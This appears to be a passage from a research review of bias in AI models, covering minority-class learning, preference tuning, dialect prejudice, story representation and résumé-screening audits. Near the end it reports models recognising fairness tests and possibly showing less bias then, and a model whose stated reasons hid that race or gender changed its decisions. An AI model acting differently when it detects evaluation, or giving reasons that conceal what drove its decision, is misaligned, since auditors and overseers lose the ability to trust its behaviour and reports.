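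*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why models learn the majority's pattern first. Models learn by gradient descent, in which each step adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that reduces the total penalty fastest. This total adds the penalties on majority and minority examples together. If the minority supplies 3% of the examples, it usually has little influence on the direction of each step.

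The theory makes three main assumptions. The minority's part of the penalty must have a small slope and curvature, which is likely when the group is small and its members vary little. The majority's part must curve clearly around each point where its slope is zero, since training can settle there. Both parts must also change smoothly. Under these assumptions, every point where training on all the data could settle lies within 4τ/δ of a point where training on the majority alone could settle. Here τ is an upper limit on the slope and curvature of the minority's part, and δ is the least curvature of the majority's part near its settling points. Bachoc's team call the majority-only point a "stereotypical" solution because the minority has no influence on it. A second theorem shows that, except very close to these stereotypical solutions, a small enough step of gradient descent on the total penalty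 also reduces the majority's penalty.

Their simplest example has one adjustable number, x. The majority's penalty, x²/2, is smallest at 0, and the minority's, 0.01(x − c)²/2, is smallest at c. The total penalty is smallest at about 0.0099c, or 1% of the way from the majority's ideal to the minority's. If training starts at −2c and takes small steps, it reaches 0 after about 525 steps, having learned only what suits the majority. It needs roughly 230 more to cover nine tenths of the remaining distance to the minimum. A developer who stopped at 0 would see a very low total penalty and might not notice that training was incomplete.

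Bachoc and colleagues measured how much extra training a model needed to learn the minority class. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, and kept only part of one class, from 1% to 80% of its pictures. They noted when the model reached 90% accuracy overall and when it reached 90% on the reduced class. The table gives the extra training between these two points as a percentage of the training up to the first.

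| Model | 1% of the class kept | 10% kept | 30% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (0.5 million parameters) | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet18 (11 million) | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet101 (42 million) | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

Larger models caught up sooner. The percentages depend heavily on the accuracy threshold. For ResNet18 with 1% of the class kept, the delay falls from 292% to 61% if the target is 99% accuracy. In a test on US census records, the minority was high-income women, at 3% of the training data, and the model needed 416% more training to reach 90% accuracy on them.

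These results concern delay, so they explain exaggeration only in models that stop training too early or are too small. Both this work and Hall's tested classifiers, and nobody has shown that generators go through the same stages. "Minority" here means a small share of the data, not a marginalised group. Women are a majority in some occupations and a small minority in others, and the theory predicts that the model will neglect whichever gender is rare in each occupation.

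### What preference tuning changes

Preference tuning changes the goal of training, so the argument that a model should copy its data no longer applies. Training now rewards answers that people prefer, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typicality bias in which raters tend to choose typical text over unusual text even though both may be acceptable. The likely result resembles a low temperature, except that the model's own probabilities have changed, so the user can't simply reverse it by raising the temperature.

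The narrowing can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models trained to follow instructions to pick at random from equally likely options. The models could describe the correct distribution when asked, but they gave the same option more than 94% of the time. For some sets of options, the top choice was more than a million times as probable as the others (a gap of over 14 on a logarithmic scale). A temperature of 2 would halve the gap to 7, but the top choice would still be about 1,100 times as probable.

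Researchers disagree about which training stage causes models to lose variety. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that this loss grows at every stage after basic training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a study in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. After tuning, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test each got answers that all meant the same thing. The same paper describes researchers who traced a repeated story pattern, involving a lighthouse and a character named Elias, to 3,053 stories in one model's later training data. So a pattern that looks exaggerated compared with the web text may be a faithful copy of a much smaller collection used in later training.

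In both studies of OLMo, later training shifted the output towards women. If preference tuning only reduced variety, it would push a 60/40 split between men and women towards 100/0, and men would gain in most occupations. Tuning can therefore also change which group is favoured. Both studies cover only gender, in a single family of models.

There is less evidence about how tuning affects the portrayal of other groups. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) warned that GPT-3.5 Turbo might represent a demographic group less accurately than the older GPT-2 or GPT-3 when told to write as one of its members. This warning was based on the narrow range of narrators in the model's fiction, and the study did not compare the model's output with real members of any group. Fewer distinct voices would probably do most harm to groups that readers rarely encounter elsewhere, but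 this is a guess.

### From the data's share to the output's

Each of these causes has some evidence behind it, but nobody has measured how they combine. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, June 2026) argues that no study quantitatively connects imbalances in training data with biased output across the whole process. Basic training may establish an association in the model, and preference tuning may then reduce it or add a new bias from the people who judged the answers.

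The work on OLMo is nearly an exception, since Thaler and colleagues measured gender in the training text, the base model and the tuned model. But they did not train new versions on altered text, so they could not tell how a different share of women in the data would have changed the results. OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE on different data, but it described the result for "a ceo" without the figures needed to link the data to the output.

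Biderman and colleagues consider a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each occupation as often as they appear in US labour figures. Matching the share of women in the training pictures to that target is not enough, they write, and no current training method gives the desired result. The idealised guidance formula shows part of the difficulty. If the target is 25% women, and the model draws men and women equally often without a prompt, the training pictures would need about 37% women at w = 1 and 41% at w = 2. No single share would work for both values of w, and users can usually change w themselves.

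## What do language models assume about marginalised groups?

A language model may describe a group favourably when a prompt names it but unfavourably when the prompt only hints at it. When the prompt doesn't specify anyone's identity, the model may also leave the group out of a story or give it the weakest role. Researchers test these three situations separately, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

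### Naming the group

Chatbots usually avoid stereotypes when a test names a group and asks about it directly. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly replied that it did not know instead of falling back on a stereotype.

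The researchers then asked less directly. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people connect a group with good or bad words. Their version gives the model a list of words and asks it to write one of two labels after each. In one example, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after 14 school subjects. It gave seven subjects to each, but five of the girls' subjects were humanities and five of the boys' were sciences. The score is:

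score = (share of girls' subjects that are humanities) + (share of boys' subjects that are sciences) − 1

Here the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, 0 means it leaned neither way, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype every time.

The study, published in *PNAS* in 2025, tested eight chatbots from 2023 and 2024 for 21 stereotypes. It found bias for 19 of them, and the strongest biases concerned race. It found no bias for names of Asian and Hispanic origin, and for sexual orientation the models favoured gay people. In a second test, the models wrote profiles of two people and then gave each a task. For example, they had to decide which of two preschoolers, one Black and one white, should draw "painful" and which "joyful". These decisions also tended to disadvantage the marginalised group, but less strongly.

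Both tests measure bias relative to an even split, not the training data. The size of the scores is hard to interpret. GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words in one list and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which Bai and colleagues consider more extreme than what people do. But the human test measures reaction times, while the model must choose one of the two labels for every word. A model that always picks the likelier label can get the maximum bias score even if its preference is slight. "Black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to people, which may be one reason the bias was weaker when the test used African names.

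In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on models from 2024 and 2025. They used 15 stereotypes for which Bai's team had found consistent bias, and compared the models' ordinary answers with those they gave after generating intermediate reasoning.

| Models | Ordinary answers | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
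| GPT-4.1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning removed more than two thirds of the bias in two of the four families and almost none in the others. The OpenAI figures come from two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference between them. Claude's figures are better evidence because they come from one model with reasoning switched on and off. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause", and found no similar reduction. Reasoning therefore seems to weaken associations about social groups in particular, perhaps because developers have trained the models to avoid them.

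### Hinting at the group

The best-known test of covert bias uses dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, took 2,019 tweets in African American English and paired each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation began "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to each of a list of adjectives. They never mentioned race. For each adjective, they calculated:

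association = average of log [ P(adjective | African American English text) / P(adjective | standard English text) ]

A positive value means the model associates the adjective more with speakers of the dialect. Because the two texts in a pair have the same meaning, only the dialect can explain the difference. The researchers got similar results with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each variety, which they included because speakers of different dialects often discuss different things.

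They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models date from 2019 to 2023, so the findings are out of date as a description of the chatbots people use now. The table compares the adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans in GPT-4 and in two surveys of Americans.

| Source | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| Americans in 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
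| Americans in 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, when the prompt named African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, when the prompt only used the dialect | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

A single feature of the dialect, such as "finna" (about to), was enough to trigger the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered stronger ones. Further checks suggested that the models were not reacting to just any dialect or departure from standard English.

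Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to match the speakers with 84 occupations. The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook and guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor and economist. The strength of the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige between jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was something the defendant said or wrote, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% and 22.8% respectively.

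The experiment shows that dialect alone can change a model's decision, though no court decides cases this way. It doesn't measure how large the effect would be in a real case, where the model would have other evidence.

The paper describes the models' hidden stereotypes as more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. This doesn't establish that the models amplify human bias, because the people surveyed gave their opinion of a named group, while the models judged speakers from their dialect, with no group named. A fair comparison would ask Americans to judge the people who wrote the tweets given to the models. Their judgements might be harsh too, since the paper cites an experiment in which people judged a Black speaker less trustworthy and more criminal when he used African American English.

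Training on human feedback, a form of preference tuning, made only the overt stereotypes more favourable. When the prompt named African Americans, the average favourability of the adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2, rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had this training. When the prompt only used the dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's discussion states that models with this training show stronger covert prejudice, but its own comparison found no significant change. Larger models understood the dialect better and were more prejudiced against its speakers.

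### Dialect in newer models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. All three rated the standard English versions more favourably, and nearly every difference was statistically significant.

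When the models were given one tweet at a time, many of the gaps were small. Articulation had one of the largest, averaging 0.59 to 0.69 of a standard deviation, while determination had almost none. The gaps grew when the models were given both versions together, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3, which matters because a model that ranks people or their writing also compares them side by side.

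The traits with the largest gaps were articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication. Online workers wrote the translations and may have made the tweets more formal as well as more standard. The added formality could explain part of these gaps, but it is less likely to explain the gaps in intelligence and laziness.

In some of the tests, the prompt also stated which dialect each tweet was in. Kondapally and colleagues report that this made the bias worse, contrary to Hofmann's finding that models' prejudice stays hidden when the subject is explicit, but their detailed results are more mixed. The label increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and the small GPT-4 model when the tweets appeared together, but reduced it in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when the tweets appeared one at a time. Hofmann's prompts also named African Americans rather than a dialect, and a developer may have trained a model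 to speak well of African Americans without training it to respect a dialect.

The three models in this repeat study date from 2024, and the study did not include the tests involving jobs or trials. There is good evidence that the prejudice persisted in a later generation of models, but less evidence on whether it still changes decisions. Kondapally's team also did not test whether reasoning reduces the prejudice, as it reduced the associations in Claude.

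### Leaving identity open

Most people who ask a chatbot for a story do not specify the characters' race. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) studied what models write in such cases. Between August and November 2023, they collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The 100 prompts covered school, work and relationships, and each asked for a story about an "American". Half of the prompts gave the characters equal standing, and the other half put one character above another, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

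The researchers inferred race from first names. Each name counted fractionally towards several groups, according to how people with that name identify themselves in Florida's voter records. "Sarah", for example, counted as 74.9% white. These records don't separate Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders from larger categories, so for those two groups the team used the names of people on Wikipedia. They then divided each group's share of the characters by its share of the US population:

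representation ratio = share of characters / share of population

A ratio of 1 means the group appears as often in the stories as in the country. The figures below are medians across the five models for the prompts that gave characters equal standing.

| Group | Representation ratio |
|---|---|
| White people | 1.25 to 1.34, depending on the setting |
| Racial minorities | 0.22 to 0.66, depending on the group and setting |
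| Women | 1.07 |
| Non-binary people | 0.10 |
| Couples other than a man and a woman | 0.04 to 0.28, depending on the genders |

The method accounts for a small part of the excess of white characters, and the rest is a real departure from the population. The Florida records are 63.9% white, compared with 59.3% for the census figure the researchers used. A model whose characters had the same names as Florida's voters would therefore score about 1.08.

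Minority characters were much more common when the story included someone who needed help. The table shows how often some names appeared in the school stories, with all five models combined.

| Name | Equal standing | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
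| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

In about 18% of the 75,000 stories with a struggling student, that student was named Maria. In one of Claude's stories, Maria has just moved from Mexico and is failing Spanish, her native language, until John tutors her. Amari, a mostly Black name, is an exception, but the exception comes from one model, PaLM 2, which repeatedly gave the name to star students.

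Shieh and colleagues report that minorities are "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to see themselves portrayed as subordinate than as empowered. The largest ratio, 1,309, is for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories. Ratios of this size arise when a group almost never appears in the dominant role, so a few more stories with a star student called Juan would have reduced it sharply. The ratio of 37 for Maria is more reliable because it rests on much larger counts, and it still shows a large disparity.

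The direction of the gender bias depended on the setting. White women were about four times as common among star students as among struggling ones, but in stories about work, white men tended to have the dominant role. An audit that only counted how often women appear would not detect these patterns, because women's overall share was close to their share of the population.

### How much of the strong claim holds

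In July 2026, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji brought together much of this research in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*. They argue that language models hide their biases, amplify those of humans, become more biased with each generation and pass their biases on to people. The first three claims rest largely on studies described above. The fourth rests on hiring experiments with human participants, so it does not show what the models themselves assume.

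There is good evidence that language models have hidden biases, although the commentary overstates how hidden they are. It describes the biases as appearing when a test does not explicitly mention social categories. That is true of Hofmann's dialect test, but many of Bai's prompts contain the words "Black" and "white" and conceal only the purpose of the question.

The commentary also suggests that alignment training, which aims to make models follow human values, may spread bias. One of its main sources on this training is *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tuned two small Llama models to avoid harmful answers and tested them during training. The models' agreement with openly stereotyped statements fell almost to zero, while their bias on an indirect test stayed roughly the same. This shows that the training failed to remove the hidden bias, but not that it caused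 it.

The commentary cites five studies for its claim that models amplify bias. One concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and another concerns moral decisions, so neither is about marginalised groups. A third is about judging character from faces. The remaining two are Hofmann's study and an image study by Bianchi and colleagues, which isn't about language models. Hofmann's baseline was people's stated opinions and Bianchi's was US labour figures, so neither study can support the commentary's statement that effects in the output are exaggerated relative to the training data.

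The claim about generations has more support, but much of the evidence compares models of different sizes. Bai and colleagues found that larger models had stronger word associations but did not make more biased decisions. Hofmann also compared larger and smaller models. Zhao and colleagues come closer to comparing generations. They had models fill the two gaps in sentences such as "___ relates to good as ___ relates to bad" from a list of names, and counted how often the result matched a stereotype. Averaged over six stereotypes, the rate was 50% for Llama 2 70B and 68% for the later and larger Llama 3.1 405B. It was 60% for GPT-4 Turbo and 75% for GPT-4o.

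A model that picked one name from each group at random would match the stereotype half the time. On race, none of the six models Zhao and colleagues tested scored above 46%, so the race scores alone do not show a stereotype. The scores on gender and jobs ranged from 73% to 100%, which is clear evidence of one.

Apsel and Jones's results are hard to reconcile with a steady rise in bias. On the word test, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning had far lower bias scores than models without reasoning, and reasoning has since become standard in leading systems. Gemini and Llama showed no such improvement, so bias can rise in one company's models while it falls in another's.

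### Ten models against survey data

In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) compared 10 open models with three large US surveys, on marijuana use, diabetes and income. For each survey, Plečko tested whether the models amplified, reduced or reversed a real gap between groups.

The marijuana survey shows how the method works. Plečko compared white adults with Black and Hispanic adults, and split the difference in monthly marijuana use into three parts:

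- **The direct part** is the gap between people of the same age, sex, education and income. Here the minority adults were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use marijuana.
- **The indirect part** comes from differences in education and income, and added 0.2 points to minority use.
- **The "spurious" part** comes from differences in age and sex. It added 1.8 points, because the minority adults were younger and younger people use more marijuana.

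Together these make minority adults 1.8 points less likely to use the drug. Plečko then had each model write short life stories and used another model to extract the facts from them. In the first round, the prompt supplied everything about a real person in the survey except marijuana use, which the model filled in. In the second, the model also chose the person's education and income, and in the third it invented the whole person. The table shows the direct part of the gap for Google's Gemma 3 27B, with margins of error.

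| What Gemma filled in | Direct gap in points | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the real survey) | −3.8 ± 1.8 | |
| Marijuana use | −1.8 ± 2.7 | Dampened |
| Also education and income | +4.3 ± 2.9 | Reversed |
| Everything | −1.0 ± 8.3 | Dampened |

In the second round, Gemma portrayed minority adults as more likely to use marijuana than white adults with the same education and income. They are actually less likely to, and the error matches a familiar stereotype. The labels for the other two rounds are uncertain because both results are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

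Each model received 27 labels, one for each combination of three surveys, three parts of each gap and three rounds. Adding up the published percentages for all 10 models shows that they amplified 90 gaps (33%), dampened 126 (47%) and reversed 54 (20%). The share amplified ranged from 15% in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 3.5 27B to 44% in three others. Models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers, so an audit of one model is a poor guide to the developer's other models.

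On this evidence, amplification is common but not the usual result. The tally is rougher than it looks, though. Three of the nine real-world gaps, such as the indirect part for marijuana, were indistinguishable from zero, and these account for 90 of the 270 labels. Saying that a model amplified or reversed a gap means little when the gap may not exist. The paper also says its percentages cover only gaps that put the marginalised group at a disadvantage, but they match counts out of all 27, including a few where the group was better off.

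The tally does not refute the studies of hidden associations either. Those studies measure which words a model connects with a group, while Plečko measured whether its stories match the facts about that group. A model could do badly on one measure and well on the other. Plečko compared the stories with the real population, not with the models' training data.

A smaller gap is not always fairer, either. In the diabetes survey, minority adults had a risk 5.7 points higher than comparable white adults, but Qwen 3.5 27B, when it invented everything, made their risk 1.8 points lower. A health service that relied on such a model might overlook the people who most need testing.

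### Groups that do not exist

Language models can also form biases that have no precedent in their training data. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had language models assign tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ in ability. The models came to give different groups different kinds of work, and divided it less fairly than human participants did. Newer and larger models were worse, which supports the claim about model generations better than most studies of real groups do.

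The researchers explain this as a trade-off between trying new options (exploring) and sticking with what has worked (exploiting). Suppose that workers from groups A and B each succeed at a job 80% of the time. There is a 16% chance that the first worker from A succeeds and the first from B fails. A model that then keeps choosing A will get many successes but never collect the evidence that B is just as good, so it ends up with a rule about the groups that began with one chance failure.

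The training data cannot contain stereotypes about groups that the researchers made up, so removing stereotypes from it would not prevent this. The models may still have learned from that data to settle on an answer too early. The commentary by Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji gives language models' preference for text written by language models as a second example of a bias that probably did not come from the data. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that models chose items with model-written descriptions more often than people did. However, comparing models with people does not show where the preference came from. Wu's experiment is stronger evidence because its groups were invented.

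## Do language models penalise marginalised job candidates?

Researchers test language models for hiring bias using résumés that differ only in the candidate's apparent identity, and the results conflict. Programs that rank résumés by their similarity to a job advert have disadvantaged Black men. Chatbots have more often favoured women, while their treatment of Black candidates ranges from a small penalty to a clear preference. The evidence on disability is more limited and points to a penalty for disabled candidates.

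### Changing only the name

The matched résumé audit began as a test of human employers. Researchers copy a résumé and change only a signal of identity, usually the name, so any consistent difference in the response must come from that signal. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a response in that study by 2.1 percentage points. Audits of language models use the same method, with the model in place of the employer.

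The method isolates the effect of a name on one step of hiring, so it provides little evidence about who finally gets the job. A name can also suggest income or citizenship, so a racial gap may partly reflect those. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, point out that software that deleted every name would pass the test perfectly but could still mark people down for other details linked to race or gender.

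Real applicants also have different records. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to get a 5, but less likely to get at least a 4. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that which group benefits can depend on the cut-off an employer chooses.

The audits described here also test general-purpose models with the researchers' own prompts, whereas many employers buy finished products. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminate against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling does not settle whether the claims are true.

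### Ranking résumés by similarity

The clearest evidence of penalties comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which used embedding models rather than a chatbot's answers. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers. The program scales each list to the same overall magnitude, multiplies the résumé's numbers by the matching numbers for the job description, and adds up the results. A higher total means the two texts are more alike. Résumés are ranked by their totals, and the employer reads only those at the top.

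The researchers added names to 554 résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions. For each of three models and nine occupations, they took the 10% of résumés most similar to the job descriptions and tested whether one group was over-represented, which made 27 tests per comparison.

| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
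| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |

These are percentages of tests with a statistically significant difference of any size, so they do not show how many more white candidates reached the top 10%.

The racial result also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appear about 5.5 times as often in text as the Black men's names, to imitate a real pool of applicants. When they used equally common names instead, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding to how rare a name was more than to race. Black applicants would still be at a disadvantage in that case, because distinctively Black names are rarer.

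*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found that similarity rankings can be as sensitive to small edits unrelated to identity as to changes of race or gender. Auditors of systems that use these rankings need to test some of these unrelated edits too, or they may mistake general instability for bias against a group.

### Scoring one candidate at a time

Chatbots gave different results in the same year. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of their 801 teaching applications, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had eight models rate them. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the model was told to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, and when the researchers replaced the name of the diverse Texas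 district with that of a mostly white one in West Virginia. *JobFair* (2024) found a significant gender gap against men in seven of ten models.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a penalty that would barely have shown up in an audit of race alone. GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. The researchers assigned names, experience and education at random, so the groups were equally qualified on average.

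| Candidates | Score compared with white men |
|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 |
| White women | +0.223 |
| Black men | −0.303 |

An and colleagues found that Black candidates scored 0.07 points below white candidates overall. This gap is small because it averages a larger penalty for Black men, who scored 0.303 points below white men, with an advantage for Black women, who scored 0.156 points above white women.

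The score differences are small, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would pass. Compared with equally qualified white men, Black women's chances of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher, white women's 1.4 points higher and Black men's 1.4 points lower.

The team later added four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and that "most" scored Black men lower. The article also calls both patterns consistent across all five models, but "most" does not support that claim for Black men.

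The choice of baseline can also create an apparent penalty. Some audits compare each group with a résumé that has no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), adding either a man's or a woman's name lowered the score one version of Gemini gave an underqualified candidate, but raised the score a version of Claude gave a well-qualified one. *FAIRE* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B scored the original résumés higher than the versions for every racial group, including white candidates. The Black candidates' results alone would look like discrimination, even though scores fell for every group.

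### Choosing between two

Models can show a preference when choosing between candidates that doesn't appear when they score them. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then repeated the test with the names swapped. Across 30,690 decisions in 70 professions, the models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. Reasoning models were no less biased than the others.

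When the same models scored the CVs one at a time, women's average advantage was only 0.09 of a standard deviation, and it was not significant in any single model. The two results are compatible because a slight preference will seldom move a CV from 7 to 8 out of 10, but it can decide the choice between two nearly equal candidates.

Although the models preferred women overall, their choices still reflected occupational stereotypes. They chose women more often in professions that already employ more women, with a correlation of 0.48, and carpentry was the only profession where women's advantage was not statistically significant.

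The order of the CVs had a larger effect than gender, since the models chose whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time. *Fragile preferences* found a stronger effect in GPT-4o-mini, which chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time when comparing a man and a woman. An employer who always listed applicants alphabetically would give some a large, arbitrary advantage.

Race mattered much less in paired choices. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the conservative American think tank the Manhattan Institute, tested 20 models on decisions such as promotions, university admissions and mortgages. White candidates did very slightly worse when the documents stated ethnicity, and no group had an advantage when only the names suggested it. The models chose women for 56.4% of the favourable outcomes, but chose men and women about equally for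 unfavourable ones, such as layoffs and evictions.

### What a company's details change

Most of these prompts were much barer than a real employer's. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias in any model. It then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. In Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 points to 11.

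The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men whenever a gap appeared. The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's page, which had seemed a likely cause. Asking the three commercial models to reason step by step removed the racial gap, except when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

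In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision about a résumé changed with the candidate's race or gender, but its stated reasons never mentioned either, so reading them would not have helped detect the bias. Removing names might not reduce the bias much, because the models also favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to alumni groups of Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions.

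The wording of a job advert may also affect how a model assesses candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study in which adverts in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT repeated this gendered framing when it assessed candidates. A model that favours women when the job description is neutral might not do so when the description is written with men in mind.

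### Whether newer models differ

Gao and colleagues argue that the direction of the bias changed between 2023 and 2024. They gave 14 models real entry-level job postings and asked for a "yes" or "no" to each candidate. Every model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively white or Black. Most pairs received the same answer twice, so the gap depends on the rest:

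gap = 100 × (pairs where only the white candidate got a yes − pairs where only the Black candidate did) / all pairs

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points (100 × (953 − 443) / 24,024). None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates, and nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women.

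The model's age can't be the whole explanation, because other audits of GPT-3.5 reached different results. An and colleagues found that it favoured women and marked down only Black men, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured women and all three minority groups. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, but *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé studies of the same version. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none. Differences in the résumés and prompts must explain some of the disagreement.

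Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, directly tested the effect of question format. They made 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most recent in any of these audits. The models rated job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minorities in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction.

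For job applicants, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points against Black candidates, with a margin of error from 0.5 points against them to 0.2 in their favour. Ratings favoured Black candidates by 0.05 points out of 5. The study used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, and its prompts were minimal. Karvonen and Marks found that minimal prompts can hide bias, so a real company's instructions might still produce a gap in these models.

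Models may also show less bias when they detect a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one application under different names, the models always ranked them equally, and 89% of the time they described the request, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias. The models also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. The researchers therefore took their ranking results from groups of applications that varied in quality, where the models mentioned a test only 2% of the time.

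A larger audit from November 2026 found that language models estimated lower salaries for women than for men. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They had five models estimate a salary for each version, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. The models, which include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are older than the audit.

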